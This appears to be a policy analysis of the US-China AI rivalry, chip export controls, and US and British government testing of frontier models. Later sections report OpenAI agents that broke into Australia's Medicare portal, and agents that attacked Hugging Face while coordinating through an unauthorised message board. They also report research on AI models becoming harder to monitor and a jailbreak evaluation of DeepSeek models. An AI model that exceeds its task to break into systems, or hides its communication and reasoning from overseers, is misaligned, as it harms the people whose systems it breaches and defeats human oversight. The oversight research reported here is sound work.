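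The state's spending follows similar priorities. The third round of its main chip fund, set up in 2024, has 344 billion yuan (about $47 billion), while a national AI fund announced in early 2025 has 60 billion yuan (about $8 billion). *DeepSeek Raises $12B+, Manus Lands $500M After Its Meta Split* (Peng, 2026) reports that in October 2026 DeepSeek alone was seeking at least $12 billion, more than the entire AI fund, with backing from the technology company Tencent. The state also steers data centres to western provinces with cheap electricity, and several local governments give small companies vouchers for computing, which spreads compute among many users rather than gathering it in one place as a crash programme would.

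Chinese officials talk about loss of control more readily than Trump does. A framework that a government standards committee published in September 2025 lists it among the dangers of AI. In July 2026 Xi set out four views on international AI development, the first on openness and the second on "security and controllability". Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, traces this pairing to a 2014 speech in which Xi called security a precondition of development, and thinks Beijing has not yet decided how to balance the two. A newly added article of Chinese law likewise requires the state to support AI innovation while strengthening risk prevention, according to Legal 500's *Topics and Regulatory Trends in China's AI Governance*, although the government has published no draft of a general AI law. Such statements are easy to make, and "controllable" can also mean that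 the Party controls what a chatbot tells people, or that no foreigner can cut off the supply of parts.

Official documents are an imperfect guide to a government's aims. Biden's 2024 memorandum, for example, mentioned neither AGI nor superintelligence, even though American companies were spending heavily to build both.

### What the companies want

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, and Yang Zhilin, who founded its rival Moonshot, have both said in interviews that their goal is AGI. In September 2025, Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, described AGI as a step toward artificial superintelligence. These ambitions are much like those of OpenAI and Anthropic, and probably help attract researchers and investors in the same way.

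There is little sign that the Chinese government gave the companies this goal, but it has taken a growing interest in what they produce. In July 2026 officials discussed with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai whether to restrict foreign access to China's most advanced models, including unreleased ones. They also considered making the theft or leak of proprietary AI technology an offence under the National Security Law and limiting who may fund AI start-ups, according to the risk-analysis firm RANE (2026). The talks became public less than a month after the US government barred foreigners from using two Anthropic models.

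Such restrictions would conflict with the companies' business, because the companies have won customers abroad by publishing their model weights. *China's AI rise is powered by open-weight models* (Shen, 2026) reports that policy analysts expected a regulatory shift as these models approached the frontier. A state that wants to keep its best models at home has begun to see them as strategic, but that is a much smaller step than merging the companies or ordering them to build superintelligence.

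### How far behind China is

How close Chinese models are to American ones depends on what is measured. Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into one index and calculates how long Chinese models take to match American ones. It also compares open-weight models with closed ones, which roughly approximates the same comparison in 2026 because the best open-weight models are Chinese. Stanford University concluded in its AI Index in April that the gap had "effectively closed", according to Business Today (2026). *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) gives the position of Moonshot's Kimi K3, the largest open-weight model when it appeared in July, on another index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis.

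| Measure | Chinese position | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's index, Chinese against American models | 7 months behind on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | From 2023 to about the end of 2025 |
| Epoch AI's index, open-weight against closed models | 4 months behind on average | Since January 2026 |
| Stanford's comparison of the top models | 2.7 percent behind | March 2026 |
| Artificial Analysis index | Kimi K3 third, behind Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 | July 2026 |
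| Share of the world's AI compute, as estimated in Foreign Affairs | About 10 percent, against 70 percent for American firms | Mid-2020s |

The seven-month and four-month gaps in the first two rows compare different sets of models, so they don't show that the gap is shrinking. Months are also a misleading unit when the pace of progress changes. The open-weight models were 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index, which is almost seven months of progress at the frontier's pace since late 2024 (14 points a year). If the lag was only four months, the best closed models must have been improving faster, at 24 points a year. So China can be fewer months behind without being any closer in ability.

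Stanford's 2.7 percent gap is small for everyday uses, such as help with an email, but it is weak evidence about the hardest tasks, such as hacking or AI research, which matter most to the security argument. Earlier editions of the AI Index took this comparison from Arena, a website where people choose the better of two anonymous answers. If the 2026 edition did the same, a 2.7 percent lead on a rating of about 1,500 is 40 points, which means people would prefer the American model about 56 percent of the time. The comparison also dates from March, before Anthropic announced Mythos.

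Moonshot's own figures for Kimi K3 show the same unevenness. The model beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot chose, GPT-5.6 on 19 and Fable 5 on only 12. RANE describes another Chinese model, Z.ai's GLM-5.2, as almost as good as Mythos at finding software flaws. But Mythos's clearest advance was in writing exploits, so nearly matching it at finding flaws is less impressive than nearly matching it at writing exploits would be.

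All these tests cover only released models. American companies have much stronger models internally, according to the employees who spoke to Axios in November, and the government's review can delay a release by a month or more. So the true gap is probably wider than the gap between released models, unless Chinese companies are holding back as much.

The difference in compute also suggests a wider gap, since Chinese firms have about a seventh as much as American firms. Epoch AI has estimated that the compute used in the largest training runs grows roughly fivefold each year. At that rate, a sevenfold shortage would put Chinese firms about 14 months behind (log 7 / log 5 ≈ 1.2 years). The measured lag is half that or less, so they must be making up the difference through efficient methods, chips rented abroad, or copying. American companies accuse them of distillation, which means training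 a model on a stronger model's answers.

If copying explains much of China's progress, the race looks different from the one Trump describes. A company that learns from the leader's models can stay close behind but will find it hard to overtake the leader, and it would slow down somewhat if the leader did. How much copying contributes is unknown. Kimi K3's size suggests that Moonshot can also do a great deal by itself.

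Whether the lead is seven months or four matters a lot for the safety argument. A three-month pause like the one Aschenbrenner had in mind would cut a seven-month lead to four months, and a four-month lead to one.

### The sceptical case and the missile gap

Doubts about the race predate the chip controls. *An AI race for strategic advantage* (Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2018) distinguished the dangers of talking about a race from the dangers of being in one. Talk of a race can do harm even if nobody is racing, because each government prepares in response to the other's rhetoric. Such talk also makes caution look like disloyalty. The think tank Chatham House (2023) listed the idea of a race between states among the assumptions entrenched in AI policy despite the evidence against them.

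In *The Most Dangerous Fiction* (2025), Ó hÉigeartaigh argues that American claims about a race to superintelligence go well beyond the evidence on China's intentions, and that acting on those claims could start such a race. The public record mostly supports his first point. The second is harder to test, though Beijing's discussions in July 2026, soon after the American action against Anthropic, are the kind of response he feared.

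The missile gap shows how careful analysts can make such a mistake. In August 1958, less than a year after Sputnik, American intelligence agencies concluded that the Soviet Union had the technical and industrial capability to field 100 intercontinental missiles in 1960 and perhaps 500 in 1961 or 1962. By September 1961, using satellite photographs, they estimated that it had 10 to 25 launchers, when it actually had four.

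Politicians and journalists treated the analysts' estimates of what Soviet factories could build as forecasts of what the factories would build. But Khrushchev had chosen to deploy only a handful of his first missile, which was clumsy and slow to fuel, and to wait for a better one. His boasts hid that choice. The US Air Force, which wanted more missiles of its own, generally gave the highest estimates. John F. Kennedy campaigned on the gap in 1960.

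Claims about China make the same leap when they infer a decision to race for superintelligence from its electricity supply, engineers and chip funds. The people making them often also stand to gain, since AI companies want power and permits and the Pentagon wants funding. One important difference is that anyone with enough chips can download and test Kimi K3, whereas no American could get hold of a Soviet missile to test. Outsiders can therefore measure Chinese ability fairly well as long as Chinese companies keep publishing their best models, but they cannot measure China's intentions that way.

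Supporters of racing can reasonably reply that intentions can change faster than capacity. The missile gap did not exist in 1961, but by about 1970 the Soviet Union had more intercontinental missiles than the United States. A planner who had relied on Khrushchev's restraint would have been right for a few years and then badly wrong. Sceptics can answer that the Americans had meanwhile built about a thousand missiles, partly because of the imaginary gap, and that this was one reason the Soviets built so many. Both points seem correct, so the case is a poor argument for either complacency or alarm.

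The compute estimates suggest that a sudden Chinese crash programme would not immediately put China ahead. If five large companies equally shared the American 70 percent of the world's AI compute, each would have about 14 percent. A Chinese project that pooled all the country's AI compute would have 10 percent and leave none for Chinese customers. China would need more chips to do better, and getting them would take longer than changing its policy. A crash programme is still possible and would be serious, but American officials would probably have some time to respond, which weakens the case for racing before one exists.

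### What American chip controls do

Washington has both tightened and loosened its controls on chip sales to China. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began to judge licence applications for chips such as Nvidia's H200 case by case, instead of presuming that it would refuse them, according to the law firm Baker McKenzie. Sellers must show, among other things, that American buyers have enough supply. Tang and Tran (2026) concluded in *A Changing Export Control Landscape* that these sales would help Chinese firms make up for their lack of compute in the short term. By November there had been few orders. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Chinese firms were trying to build their own chips and were "probably many years behind" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

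The rental market was the larger gap in the controls. A Chinese company could rent chips that it was not allowed to import, using a data centre in, say, Malaysia. In May the Commerce Department's export-control bureau, BIS (2026), reminded sellers that they needed a licence to supply chips to Chinese-owned companies anywhere in the world. The reminder did not settle whether the controls applied when a Chinese customer rented chips that someone else owned.

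Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains a US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026. A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go into a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies that have their headquarters or ultimate parent in China or certain other countries. Significant means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of a chip's speed and precision. Data centres that work as one system are counted together. Those already serving such customers have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence. The Commerce Department also added licence requirements for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American companies.

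An H100 or H200 rates about 15,800 on this scale, so the threshold is roughly 760 chips. DeepSeek reported that training V3, the model on which it based R1, took 2.8 million chip-hours. Its chips were about as fast as these, so the same training would take five months on 760 chips. Kimi K3 has four times as many parameters as V3. A company that stayed below the threshold could therefore still do useful research, but it could hardly train a competitive flagship model.

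Chinese developers seem to agree that rented chips matter. The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to them. Moonshot has reason to exaggerate the harm, and it may find other chips. But the estimate fits with Chinese models lagging only briefly despite China's small share of compute.

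### Time for safety, or a harder rivalry

The controls have probably lengthened the American lead. The best theoretical case for them comes from the race model of Armstrong and colleagues, in which a longer lead improves safety as long as hostility doesn't grow by as large a factor. Hostility in that model cannot exceed 1, so if hostility between the two countries is already above 0.5, Chinese resentment of the controls could not increase it enough to cancel out a doubling of the lead.

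It assumes, however, that the leader uses its extra time to be careful. Trump declined to do that in September, and the main example of anyone doing so is the six-week delay Anthropic announced in November. If American companies keep training as fast as they can, the controls preserve a lead, but their only safety benefit is keeping dangerous abilities out of some foreign hands for a few more months.

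There is also fair evidence that American export controls have done damage. The German research institute MERICS found in 2023 that Beijing was increasingly planning for self-reliance in AI, partly in response to the controls. In the autumn of 2025 the United States greatly expanded them, and China answered with sweeping restrictions on rare earths, which many in Washington considered disproportionate. Geopolitechs' *Facts and Analysis of the Recent U.S.–China Dispute over Export Controls* presents the Chinese trade scholar Cui Fan's view that the dispute began with the American expansion. The weak demand for H200s suggests that some of the damage may be permanent, because once China has learned not to rely on American chips, it may not return to them when Washington offers them.

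China was already seeking independence in chips before the US export controls of October 2022, and its first large chip fund dates from 2014. The controls gave Chinese companies a stronger reason to buy the domestic chips that the state already wanted them to buy. A lasting relaxation of the controls would therefore give China more compute immediately and might do little to reduce the rivalry, unless Washington got something specific in return.

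On 16 October 2026, China proposed a similar policy of export controls on 40 technologies, 23 of them in AI. DIGITIMES's *China's proposed AI export controls target top-ranked foundation models, advanced agents* (2026) lists foundation models, agents, chip design and large computing clusters among the targets. According to Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of 14 of the technologies and restrict exports of the other 26, and the commerce ministry said it was routine and not aimed at any particular country.

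According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the proposed rules would apply when a company deploys a restricted model abroad but not when foreigners use one through a website or app. Technology that is already public would be exempt, and open-source exports would get simpler licensing. One stated purpose is to prevent the misuse of systems that can write and modify malicious software on their own. Companies have had to register some transfers since the day of the announcement. Within ten days of the announcement, DeepSeek and MiniMax had clearance to take models abroad, according to an account linked to state television that is cited in Stan's *DeepSeek and MiniMax clear China AI export controls for overseas use* (2026).

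These controls will hardly slow the American companies, which do not depend on Chinese models, but they could have a larger effect on what outsiders know about Chinese AI. If Beijing used its new licences to keep the strongest models in China, American analysts would have to estimate the country's abilities from its chips and electricity. Those estimates would be less reliable, at a time when governments were giving them more weight.

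### The talks

The two governments have been negotiating while they tighten these rules. In *US-China AI rivalry, part 2*, Li (2026) saw the plan for a dialogue in July as a sign more of a changing rivalry than of easing tensions. In September their teams held exchanges that China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called candid, in-depth and constructive. Days later, at the White House, Trump and Xi agreed on a channel for warning each other of serious AI incidents and on a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that was to meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026). According to the White House, they also agreed to use Trump's name for the technology (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026).

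Bessent described the American aims in a speech on 10 November, saying he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping people in charge of them, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Sharing tests is a sensible place to start, because a better test for loss of control makes both countries safer and gives neither much of an advantage. Tests for hacking ability are harder to share, and the US government classifies its own.

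Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, the day the rule on rented chips took effect. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, while Xi wanted AI to remain under human control, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026). They agreed that people should be involved in military decisions that use AI, extending an earlier understanding about nuclear weapons. Bessent first said this covered "any military decisions" but later said it covered only "major" actions or operations, which would leave out most uses of drones. Neither side had explained how the agreement would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026). Such a promise is almost impossible to verify, because software that waits for a person's approval looks the same from outside as software that doesn't.

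The incident channel is more useful and requires less trust. If an escaped AI system attacked Chinese networks from American servers, an early call could keep Beijing from mistaking the attack for an act of war, a confusion that troubled RAND's players. But shortly before the Shenzhen meeting, the governments had not said who would staff the channel or what would follow an alert (EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026)). A government can also pass on only what its companies have told it. If OpenAI was as slow to tell Washington about its runaway agents as it was to tell the public, Washington could not have warned Beijing for weeks, even with a working channel.

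None of these agreements limits how fast either country develops AI. Bessent said the military understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. Trump and Xi are due to meet for the fourth time this year at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, with tariffs still unsettled.

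## Government testing of frontier models in the United States and Britain

Bessent wants the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced AI models. In the United States and Britain, the officials who develop these methods can test an unreleased model only if its maker agrees. Each government set up an AI Safety Institute for this work in November 2023 and dropped "safety" from its name in 2025, when both wanted AI to bring economic growth and national power.

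### From the AI Safety Institute to CAISI

The Biden administration put the American institute inside the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a Commerce Department agency that develops measurements and technical standards but does not regulate companies. Congress allowed the institute up to $10 million for 2024. Anthropic later offered $100 million worth of free use of one model, Mythos.

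In August 2024 the institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI. By the end of the year, it and its British counterpart had jointly tested a new model from each company and published the results. The tests measured how much the models could help with biology, hacking, and software and AI research.

The institute lost influence when Trump returned to office. Its director, Elizabeth Kelly, left in February 2025. The same month, the administration sent none of the institute's staff to an international AI summit in Paris, where Vice President Vance said the future of AI would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety".

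In June 2025 Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). He kept the voluntary agreements and the tests for hacking, biological and chemical dangers. He also told the centre to assess foreign AI systems, including for back doors, and to resist foreign rules that might burden American companies. The last task fits badly with testing, because evidence that an American model is dangerous could help a foreign government justify such rules.

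CAISI's choice of test subjects soon reflected the rivalry with China. In September 2025 it published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models. When testers used a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94 percent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American models tested. This is useful safety evidence, and outsiders can check it because DeepSeek publishes its model weights. The evaluation also helped an administration that wanted other countries to buy American AI.

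On 5 May 2026, four weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos, CAISI signed agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. MeriTalk reported that CAISI had also renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to reflect the Trump administration's priorities. That brought the number of companies with agreements to five, not including Meta.

Under the new agreements, CAISI can test models before and after release, according to Digital Policy Alert's *frontier AI national security testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI* (2026). Developers may also supply versions with weaker safeguards or none. If an ordinary model refuses to explain how to make a weapon, testers cannot tell whether it could. Testing a version that doesn't refuse shows what someone who stole or jailbroke the model could get from it. Testers still need the ordinary version to find out how hard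 the safeguards are to break.

CAISI cannot make a company submit a model, delay a release or fix a fault. Its new director, Chris Fall, called independent measurement "essential to understanding frontier AI", but he reports to a department that also promotes American AI exports. After the June order gave the National Security Agency the leading role in classified hacking tests, CAISI had less influence over which models the government examined.

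It also published less while officials put the order into effect. When they settled the details of the tests in August, a White House official did not immediately say what the government would measure or how it would report the results (Rozen, 2026, *US finalizes voluntary AI safety tests, White House official says*).

Some secrecy makes tests more accurate. In July NIST announced a separate platform that grades models on data unavailable elsewhere (Kelley, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*, 2026). If developers had the questions, they could train a model on them, and a high score would mean little. But officials can keep the questions secret and still publish the scores, the methods and the margin of error. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026), a proposal for strengthening the June order, argues that the public should not have to rely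 on "institutional faith rather than verifiable evidence".

### Britain's AI Security Institute

Britain's institute grew out of a government taskforce that began with £100 million, so it had far more money than its American counterpart from the start. It calls itself the world's largest government team working on AI safety and security. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* draws on tests of more than 30 frontier systems in fields including hacking, chemistry and biology.

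In January 2025 the British government published a plan to raise economic growth through AI. The next month it renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (AISI), dropped bias and freedom of speech from the institute's work, and set up a team there to study criminal uses of AI. The same day, it announced an agreement with Anthropic to explore using AI in public services. The government was therefore testing the models of a company it also wanted as a supplier.

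After it was renamed, the institute continued to research whether people can control AI. Its staff still test models before and after release and help developers improve their safeguards, according to the UK government. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and defence scientists also work closely with the institute.

Like CAISI, AISI has no legal power to demand a model. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that AISI depends on the goodwill of the companies and that only legislation could change this. Events in September 2026 showed that AISI also depends on the goodwill of the White House.

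That month, the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give new models to AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. It wanted to make sure American systems were secure before the companies shared the models with partners, according to Reuters' *White House Asks OpenAI, Anthropic To Hold Models From British Testers* (2026). Stan (2026) quotes the reason "Because they're American companies" in *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests*.

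The security argument has some merit. If a model can find flaws in American networks, each additional copy raises the risk of a leak, and the United States may want to repair its systems first. But AISI was already handling dangerous models, having helped to test Anthropic's Fable before its release in June. The White House could have asked AISI to meet a security standard.

The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026) relayed a report that the administration had dropped the request by 11 October, 17 days after it became public. The companies may share models with AISI again, but another request could stop them just as easily. The White House may not have been the only obstacle. Kelly (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models*, reported that it was the second time in a month that Anthropic had not submitted a model. On 12 September,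 Amodei had called for lasting access for outside evaluators.

British officials also have ties to the companies. Matt Clifford, a former AI adviser to the prime minister, took a global lobbying role at Anthropic and intended to remain chair of ARIA, which funds ambitious research with public money. Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, wrote to the minister for AI that this was a clear conflict of interest (House of Commons, *AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). Cavanaugh and Camilleri want AISI to plan research with ARIA on verifying AI and tracing what agents do. If AISI did so while Clifford remained chair, an employee of a company whose models AISI tests would help oversee AISI's research partner.

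### Models that are harder to monitor

Developers cannot guarantee that an AI agent will behave as they intend, so they also try to catch it when it doesn't. They often use a second language model to monitor the agent's actions, the reasoning it writes as it works, or both. The monitor can block an action before it does harm.

In May 2026 AISI researchers warned that such oversight was likely to become less reliable. While testing new models before release, they then tracked the conditions this oversight depends on. On 2 December Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of these conditions were weakening, some faster than they had expected. In particular, models increasingly solve hard problems without showing their reasoning, which leaves less reasoning to monitor.

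A small decline can matter a great deal. If a hypothetical monitor goes from catching 99 percent of harmful actions to catching 97 percent, it misses three times as many. The finding means that people are less likely to notice when new models misbehave, not that the models misbehave more often. The decline also affects the tests, since evaluators use a model's written reasoning to judge why it did something.

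AISI could detect this trend because it had tested models from several developers over time. A company knows its own models best but rarely gets to examine a rival's before release. The 17-day hold was too short to harm the study, but a long one would have left AISI without the newest models, where it most needed to look for changes.

Three days earlier, AISI's directors had given the prime minister, Andy Burnham, a broader warning in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). They wrote that nobody knows how to make a model consistently act as its developers intend, and that there is "no reliable evidence" that current methods will keep more capable systems safe, according to *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight* (Faisal, 2026). They also reported that OpenAI valued its research agents' usage in September at about twice what it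 paid its researchers, not counting shares. That figure shows how heavily the company relied on the agents, but it measures the price of the computing rather than how much useful research they did.

### The Medicare breach

Testing a model before release does not ensure that a government finds out if the model later causes harm. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent broke into an online portal for statistics on Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. It accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI did not tell the Australian government until September, at least two months later.

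Prime Minister Anthony Albanese described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and told Sam Altman he was disappointed by the late disclosure. Hollingworth (2026) reports in *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”* that three other government systems may also have been compromised. Albanese considered the direct effects minor, but Australian officials needed to know at the time whether the agent had left anything behind and whether the same weakness existed elsewhere.

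Emails and text messages revealed that the Australian government added to the company's delay, according to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). For a warning to be useful, someone at the company must notice the problem, the company must tell the affected government, and officials there must tell whoever can act on it. CAISI's testing agreements mainly concern the models. The reporting system that Trump's task force is planning would alert the US government, so Australia would still depend on the company or American officials for a warning.

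Britain would have had a similar gap. On 4 September, before the Medicare breach became public, Onwurah asked the minister what reporting rules applied to incidents such as the attack on Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models. In that attack, OpenAI's agents had coordinated through an unauthorised message board. The British government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would require reports of serious attacks within 24 hours, but mainly from organisations that provide essential services or data centres. Ministers have promised only to review whether it should cover government services, which would include a portal like Medicare's. Victims also cannot report attacks they haven't noticed, though the developer may have a record of what its agent did.

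### The dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI brought in the evaluator METR to investigate the Hugging Face attack, and METR published a detailed report in late August. By early October OpenAI had dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni. Tech Times UK's *OpenAI Fires Three Researchers Over Alleged Sharing of Sensitive Information* (2026) mentioned reports that some material might have gone to an outside safety organisation.

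OpenAI said an investigation found that the three safety researchers it fired had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information, according to *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (Chan, 2026). The company called this a "breach of trust" and said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out". It gave no further details.

The researchers say that OpenAI put its corporate interests before safety. Korbak was told he was dismissed because of how he had communicated with METR, although talking to METR was his job. Balesni had been working with other companies on commitments to keep AI monitorable. The researchers' letter to OpenAI's oversight groups says he removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. The researchers feared that the company's statements about the dismissals would discourage colleagues from disagreeing openly about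 safety.

A company can have good reason to dismiss people who pass on secrets, especially secrets about weaknesses that hackers could use, and people who remove the details they consider sensitive may still break the company's rules. But OpenAI has not said which information it meant, so outsiders cannot judge from the published evidence whether the rule was reasonable or whether the researchers broke it.

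Whichever account is right, the dispute may make evaluators' work harder. Evaluators learn a lot from talking with staff, who will probably say less if they are unsure what they may share. Before an investigation begins, the company and the evaluator could agree in writing on what employees may share and whom to ask when in doubt. A law could also protect employees who answer a government evaluator's questions truthfully, which neither CAISI nor AISI can do through a voluntary agreement alone.

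### Security mandates and safety mandates

The best reason to have security officials test models is that they know things other evaluators don't. Someone with a security clearance can learn where a terrorist group failed in making a biological weapon, and test whether a model helps with that step. A private evaluator might spend weeks on steps the group had already mastered. For nuclear weapons, an evaluator without clearance may not be allowed to know whether a model's answer is correct. Companies may also be more willing to share a model that has no safeguards with people who are used to keeping secrets.

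Security officials can also draw on stronger powers. In June 2026 the government used export controls to take two Anthropic models out of use, which no American safety law would have allowed, though CAISI did not hold that power. The security label may also have protected CAISI politically. Trump cancelled Biden's AI order and dismissed much of what people called AI safety, yet his administration kept the institute and expanded its agreements.

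Tests done under a narrow security mandate can miss the danger that the Medicare breach revealed. A hacking test usually measures whether a model can break into a system when told to, not whether an agent will break in when nobody wants it to. Two models could get the same score even if one were much more likely to do this. The tests in Trump's June order measure only ability. The Atlantic Council's *AI is sprinting past human control. Can testing and evaluation catch up?* (2026) likewise finds that frontier AI is exposing the limits of current testing.

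Treating models as national-security assets also makes governments less willing to share them. A second tester is useful for safety because it may find what the first one missed, and the White House gave up that check for 17 days. If two testers each have a 70 percent chance of finding a fault and work independently, the chance that both miss it is only 9 percent (0.3 × 0.3). A second test still helps if the testers use similar methods, but the benefit is smaller. The two countries' testers may share some blind spots because AISI's free testing software, Inspect, is already in use in the United States.

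The British case suggests that a security mandate need not be narrow or secretive. AISI has "security" in its name and works with intelligence officials, but it studies loss of control and has published alarming results about it. The two institutes differ in more than name, since AISI has more money than CAISI and Britain has less to lose from bad news about American companies. Whether political leaders let testers look for and publish inconvenient findings seems to matter more. Burnham asked AISI to release its letter, whereas American officials told CAISI to stop publishing.

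### The Manchester Compact

On 30 November, the day AISI released the letter, Burnham told a parliamentary committee that AI might be close to improving itself with little or no human involvement. He wants countries to agree on a "Manchester Compact" in 2027, when Britain holds the presidency of the G20 group of large economies. The Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026) lists four "guardrails":

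| Guardrail | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI does what people want, and they can tell when it goes wrong and step in | AISI knows of no reliable way to ensure the first part and finds the second getting harder |
| Developers are open about the risks and report incidents quickly | OpenAI took at least two months to tell Australia about the Medicare breach |
| Independent experts can check how developers manage the risks | American and British testers need the companies' consent |
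| The public can be confident that AI does good and stays out of the hands of bad actors | Governments test for some kinds of misuse, but have no agreed measure of the rest |

Governments could put the second and third guardrails into law now, because these only require companies to disclose information and admit inspectors. The first is much harder because it requires solving a scientific problem. If nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will behave, a government that took this guardrail literally would have to stop companies from building models that existing methods cannot control. Burnham has not said he would do this.

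The G20 includes both the United States and China, so an agreement there could cover nearly all frontier developers. Xi and Trump have each endorsed some human control over AI. But Trump rejects global regulation, and the Accord he supports lets companies choose their own auditors. He may be willing to sign a statement of principle that doesn't change those arrangements. China might object to foreign experts examining its companies' models.

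Burnham has offered AISI's expertise to other countries and to the companies, and AISI was due to publish proposed international standards before the G20 meeting in Miami in mid-December. The latest British budget provided £500 million for testing frontier AI, for AI-powered cyber defences and for protecting schools, hospitals and councils, but it is unclear how much will go to testing. More money could pay for staff and computing, but AISI would still need American companies to supply most of the models it tests.
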